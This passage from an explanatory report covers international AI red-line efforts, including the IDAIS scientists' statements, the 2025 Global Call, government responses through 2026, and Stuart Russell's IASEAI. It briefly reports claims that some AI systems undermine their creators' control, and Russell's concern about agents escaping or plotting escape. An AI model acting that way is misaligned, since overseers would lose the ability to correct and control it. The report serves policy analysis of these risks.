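The newest part of the statement was on verification. The scientists wanted ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI, including declarations of large training runs, without learning the other's secrets. They suggested research into independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips, and the statement says only that these may work between states in future.

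The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on deception and loss of control. The scientists declared that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Sixteen months earlier, in Beijing, they had wanted workable tests for the red lines before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing one. According to IDAIS, the Shanghai statement relies on examples and case studies, which can show that such behaviour occurs but not how common it is. The statement calls for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards.

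Russell convened the Oxford and Venice meetings, attended the one in Shanghai and signed all four statements, according to the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026 but does not appear to have published a statement from one. Researchers reached agreement elsewhere that year in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, which covers verification and the risk of losing control but sets out research priorities rather than prohibitions.

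The dialogues' influence on governments is hard to judge. Zhang said in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the statements in forming their policies, but he was one of the conveners and named no particular law. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. He credits Pugwash with helping bring about several arms control treaties. The earliest, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came six years after the first conference.

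### The Global Call

On 22 September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting in New York. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised it with two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and to make sure by then that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

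More than 200 people and 70 organisations signed the call. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports that the signatories include ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. It also names signatories from the AI industry, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Russell said that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history, and that world powers must "act decisively to ensure it is not the last".

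The Call does not say which red lines governments should adopt, but its creators offered examples. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* reported them: putting AI in command of nuclear arsenals, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, social scoring, cyberattacks and impersonating people. Most of these are human uses of AI. A treaty limited to these examples could satisfy the Call without requiring developers to prove how their systems behave, the central requirement in Russell's own proposal.

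Leaving the list open helped people with different fears to sign. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in his newsletter that he could not fully endorse the claim that AI could "soon" far surpass human capabilities, but had signed because "we have let too much slide". The open list also leaves it unclear exactly what an agreement would have to contain.

A companion post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, responds to the complaint that red lines are too vague. It proposes that regulators define what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then use particular cases to narrow the grey area. This works well for self-replication. For power seeking, the post suggests banning any action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". But an agent that installs a useful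 program on its owner's instructions may violate that ban. The post also suggests listing special cases, but the list would have to be long.

The post considers whether companies could comply and concludes that, for many of today's language models, "probably they cannot". The models are opaque, and even if someone could analyze them, the analysis would probably show that they do cross the lines, because imitating people accurately does not make a model safe. A low average error rate would not be enough either, because attackers search for prompts that defeat a safeguard. If one prompt in a million works, somebody may find it and share it. The post, like Russell, says that developers who fail must design something else. The Call never mentions proof, which may have made it easier for people at the leading companies to sign.

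### What governments did next

Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

Other governments kept talking, but mostly about subjects other than red lines. The New Delhi summit drew delegates from more than 100 countries, and its stated goal, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, was to turn the conversation towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The General Assembly had set it up to discuss cooperation and share lessons, not to negotiate a treaty. In the consultations beforehand, governments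 were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States took part at working level and spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Safety moved up the agenda in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. The UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", Aguirre reports. The same day, 22 leaders and ministers issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution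 would resemble the body the scientists had proposed in Venice. But the leaders named no behaviour that AI must never engage in, and none of them represented the United States or China. That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Two of the Global Call's organisers responded on 24 September. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) recalled the deadline and asked all governments to open negotiations "now" on international thresholds and an authority that could verify them. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads, signed it. The organisers' first priority had become a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that improves itself. The Beijing scientists had put self-improvement in their first red line.

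Washington was more willing to deal with Beijing directly. The two governments agreed at a summit in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the governments began a dialogue on AI in September, when Xi Jinping spent three days at the White House. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

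No agreement matching the Global Call existed in early December 2026, less than four weeks before its deadline. Before the Call, in November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this understanding between the two leading powers covered only one military use of AI.

### Whether states could hold each other to a red line

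Even a signed treaty might fail if one side cheated in secret. The Venice scientists replied that trusted verification has let rival states make agreements before. That is true, but disagreement over verification can also limit what a treaty covers. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left underground tests legal because the powers could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them.

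The largest AI training runs are probably the easiest thing to check, since they need big data centres that are hard to hide. But a trained model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, and a foreign inspector cannot see what it does inside a private or military building. Behavioural red lines may therefore be among the hardest rules for states to verify. A limit on self-improvement is similarly hard to verify because the work happens inside the laboratory. States might have to begin by declaring and inspecting training runs, then add rules about behaviour once the verification methods proposed in Venice exist.

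China's leaders have said they want an agreement, though some of those who expect China to cheat doubt this. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the conference where Li spoke, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the details and timetable vague. Talks may be worthwhile even without much trust. Former American officials told Chow that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

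Enforcement requires someone who can penalize violations. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the New Delhi session at which Russell spoke that rules have no practical effect without an agency to enforce them. The Beijing scientists had proposed that a country whose rules failed an international audit should lose access to global markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants each country to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements, without waiting for a treaty. The governments behind the September call could do this without the United States or China, and companies that want to sell in Europe, Canada or Australia would have a reason to comply. Market bans would have much less effect on a model that a company keeps for its own use, and none on one that an army builds for itself.

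## The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Russell leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a permanent nonprofit organisation headquartered in Paris. It promotes research on provably safe AI and presses governments to adopt enforceable rules for companies.

### Why Russell wanted a standing association

Like the guaranteed safe AI paper, IASEAI grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. According to CDAC Network, an affiliate that works on communication in humanitarian crises, progress towards cooperation between governments stalled after the summit. In May 2024 a steering committee chaired by Russell set out to create a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI, and the founders incorporated the association that November.

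At the association's first question-and-answer session for members, in January 2026, Russell explained why it was needed. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he said that both American parties took AI safety seriously until venture capitalists pushed for deregulation. He complained that technology companies ask for regulation in public while their lobbyists work to "eviscerate the European AI Act". He thought most people shared his worries but had no organised way to act on them. "We don't have 20 trillion dollars of capital behind us," he told the members, but he believed the association was much closer to public opinion than the companies were.

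Russell is president and Mark Nitzberg is interim executive director. A council develops the association's policies and guides its work on community, research, policy and education. Its community committee includes people from AI companies, such as Francesca Rossi of IBM and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face. IASEAI has more than 2,000 individual members, and in January 2026 it had 136 affiliated organisations. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate.

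IASEAI refuses gifts from corporations. Much of its known funding comes from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. The institute recommended a grant of $1.95 million for general support, according to its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), published on 17 July. It had already announced $1.85 million in February 2025. These grants total $3.8 million, which makes it hard to believe Stellar Moments' report that IASEAI runs entirely on volunteers. They also make IASEAI less than fully independent, since one of its main funders campaigns for much the same policies.

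### Safety and ethics at the first conference

IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025, days before world leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, hosted the event at its headquarters, and admission was free. Russell told the audience that humanity could have a future with safe and ethical AI or one with no AI at all. "We are currently pursuing a third option," he said, as quoted in Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*. He compared the human race to passengers about to board an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever, with no safety standards.

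In an interview for AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025), Russell said that governments must require guarantees "in the form of either statistical evidence or mathematical proof". He had not insisted on mathematical proof alone in Beijing a year earlier, either.

The speakers came from two groups that often work separately. Researchers in AI safety mostly study how people might lose control of advanced systems, while researchers in AI ethics mostly study harm that AI already does, such as discrimination. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, raised the first concern. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, he argued that language models understand text in much the way people do, but that copies of a model can share trillions of bits of knowledge at once, while people pass on a little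 at a time. He concluded that AI would therefore overtake humans, which he called a "very scary conclusion".

The journalist Maria Ressa spoke about damage already happening. According to Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, she blamed recommendation algorithms for an online information system that rewards lying, and held the AI researchers in the audience partly responsible. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental costs, warned that more efficient models may increase total energy use because people will use them more. She wanted regulators to make companies account for their energy sources and emissions.

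The two groups came closest to agreeing on autonomous AI. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for *tool AI*, constrained systems built for particular purposes, instead of AGI. Mitchell, whose field is ethics, went as far as they did. According to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's account, she said, "Fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed." Tegmark wanted regulators to inspect models before release, as they do medicines, and said that drug companies do not tell the regulator that next year's product is inevitable.

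A session on whose values AI should follow brought the two fields together on a technical problem. Companies often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It gives each answer a score and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the scores. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that Evi Micha showed this method breaks basic principles of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences.

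Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if everyone compares every pair, B wins seven comparisons and A wins six, because all five people prefer B to C. The formula therefore gives B the highest score. Micha proposed other rules for combining preferences. Russell's assistance games face the same problem when a machine serves more than one person. Mathematics can show that choosing the answer with the most wins conflicts with choosing the majority favourite, without settling which is fairer.

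Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, questioned the association's central promise, arguing that AI's main problems are social and political because companies' interests differ from the public's. He said that regulation could help but would always be imperfect, and that "getting alignment is essentially impossible". If he is right, a mathematical guarantee for one system would do little to stop a company that profits from misusing it. IASEAI implicitly addresses this objection by seeking enforceable rules as well as proofs.

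### The call to action and the AI Action Summit

IASEAI ended the conference with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. One demand was that they recognise the significance of new developments in AI. Recognition does not by itself require a government to act, but a government that expects AI to stay weak has little reason to prepare for stronger AI.

The call also asked for action to prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society. This request covers the concerns of Ressa and Stiglitz as well as the fear of losing control, but it is much vaguer than a red line. A regulator can tell whether a system copied itself, but would struggle to measure how much of a country's political trouble an algorithm caused.

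A third demand was for more publicly funded research. Public funding could help researchers develop methods of proof before any law depends on them. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme is an example of such funding.

The recommendations also included binding safety standards, which would give the association's campaign legal force. The call paired them with global cooperation, without which companies could move to countries with looser rules. Russell said the conference and the "cooperative spirit of the AI Summit series" gave him hope, but that "we must turn hope into action, soon".

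Governments met for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February. Their statement set out priorities for advancing the public interest and narrowing digital divides (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). According to Knott, 58 countries signed the statement, and it said nothing concrete about AI risks or safety. It did not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

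Some of the conference's concerns reached the governments' agenda, but binding safety standards did not. The statement's title referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which fits Stiglitz's worry about inequality and Crawford's about the environment. The conference had put safety and ethics in one programme, but this had not led governments to take up both together.

The United States and Britain declined to sign, for different reasons. The British government thought the statement lacked practical clarity and did too little on national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, wanted growth policies to come before safety and warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry. Some people outside government also welcomed the summit's change of direction, including MacCarthy (2025) in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*.

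*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, raises the possibility of a new international forum on AI risk. It cites as a precedent the 1955 Geneva conference, where government scientists shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power. IASEAI can provide this kind of technical exchange, but its conference attendees cannot commit their governments to anything.

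### Warning signals in 2026

IASEAI partnered with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, for its second conference in February 2026. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. At the New Delhi summit earlier that month, Russell had promoted the conference as a chance to work together on governance.

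On 24 February he asked the audience to "imagine, just hypothetically" that the world was developing AGI and had put tests in place, and that the systems "started failing all those tests and behaving dangerously". According to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026), he meant that AI's capabilities, behaviour and test results should already be prompting policymakers to act. His concerns included AI agents escaping human control or plotting to do so. An observed escape attempt would undermine a developer's claim to have shown that its system will never escape.

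The programme again covered much more than loss of control. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on AI and human rights. One speaker was Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose guidelines were the source of Russell's termination obligation in 2023.

### The association's priorities

The council chose its goals for 2026 from about 50 proposals. It wanted more members and regional chapters, and it aimed to improve public understanding of AI's risks. Russell hoped to turn existing public caution into political pressure.

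Several of the policy goals concern everyday use of AI. People should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. Companies should not share users' private AI conversations or use them for training, and should not let their systems make children emotionally dependent. Helen McElhinney, who directs CDAC Network, chairs a working group on the right to know. Her version of the right includes people being told when AI is shaping a decision about them.

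The policy list also includes behavioural red lines, with proof of compliance before release. Russell told members that the acceptable failure rate should depend on the harm. He said society might tolerate a system impersonating a human once a month, but for extinction he repeated his limit of about a one in 100 million chance per year.

Even the looser limit of one impersonation a month is demanding, because on a service that handles 100 million conversations a day it allows only one in 3 billion conversations. A company that runs n independent tests without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n, so it would need about 9 billion clean tests. Ordinary use would supply that many conversations in three months, but only after release. The tests would also have to include users who are trying to make the system misbehave, and those users change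 their methods. Statistical evidence alone is therefore unlikely to provide the guarantee Russell wants, even for a fairly minor red line.

This is why IASEAI's research goal matters to its policy goal. The association wants mathematical methods that can guarantee how AI behaves, including ways to specify formally what users want. Russell compared today's developers to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating people, but when the regulator asks for safety standards, the companies reply that they cannot guarantee anything because nobody knows how the birds work. He suggested that training a "giant black box" might be the wrong way to build AI if it cannot support the guarantees people need.

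### Leverage over companies

*IASEAI '25* (2025), by an attendee from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, objected that the first conference mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety. It argued that the debate must also engage people who worry about competitiveness or distrust government oversight. Russell's remarks to members suggest a different strategy. He thinks most of the public already agrees with him, so the association's task is to organise that majority. This may work in elections, but a government that sees AI as a contest with China could still resist, as the United States did in Paris.

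Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, noted that hardly any companies that buy AI attended either, although they have the most leverage to demand safety from suppliers. Russell prefers legal liability as a way to give suppliers a financial reason to make AI safer. He complained that software companies disclaim responsibility in their user agreements, citing a Microsoft licence that limits its liability to five dollars. If AI companies had to pay for the harm they cause, they would need insurance, and insurers would demand safety measures. Insurers did something similar after early domestic electricity caused fires and electrocutions, setting up Underwriters Laboratories to certify equipment.

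Liability works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $2 billion could spend $50 million to remove a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the spending is worthwhile for society. But the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million and it would save money by taking the risk. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers could pay, and nobody could collect after human extinction. Russell therefore also wants red lines and approval before release.

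Russell cited Boeing to argue that weak regulation can also hurt industry. Two crashes of the 737 Max killed 346 people and, by his figure, cost about $80 billion. The US aviation regulator did certify the aircraft, contrary to Russell's claim that Boeing had bypassed airworthiness certification, but it left much of the assessment to Boeing's own staff. The case still supports strict oversight, but it also shows how certification can fail when a company knows far more than its regulator, as AI companies do now.

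IASEAI's influence is easier to see in its membership than in law. Its 2025 call to action has had no obvious effect on any statute or treaty. The association has sought liaison status with ISO, the international standards body, which would let it contribute to draft standards but not vote on them. It is also seeking UN and UNESCO accreditation.

IASEAI could set rules for its members without waiting for any government. One proposal is a binding principle against work on lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must not take part in executions. Russell fears small, cheap weapons that terrorists could buy by the million and send to kill people of a chosen religion or ethnic group. When Google appeared to retreat in February 2025 from its promise not to work on weapons, he told AFP that the company had originally made the promise because its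 employees revolted. This suggests that researchers can sometimes change a company's policy, though perhaps not permanently. IASEAI's principle would have less force than a medical rule backed by a licensing board, because a member who disagreed could resign and go on building weapons.
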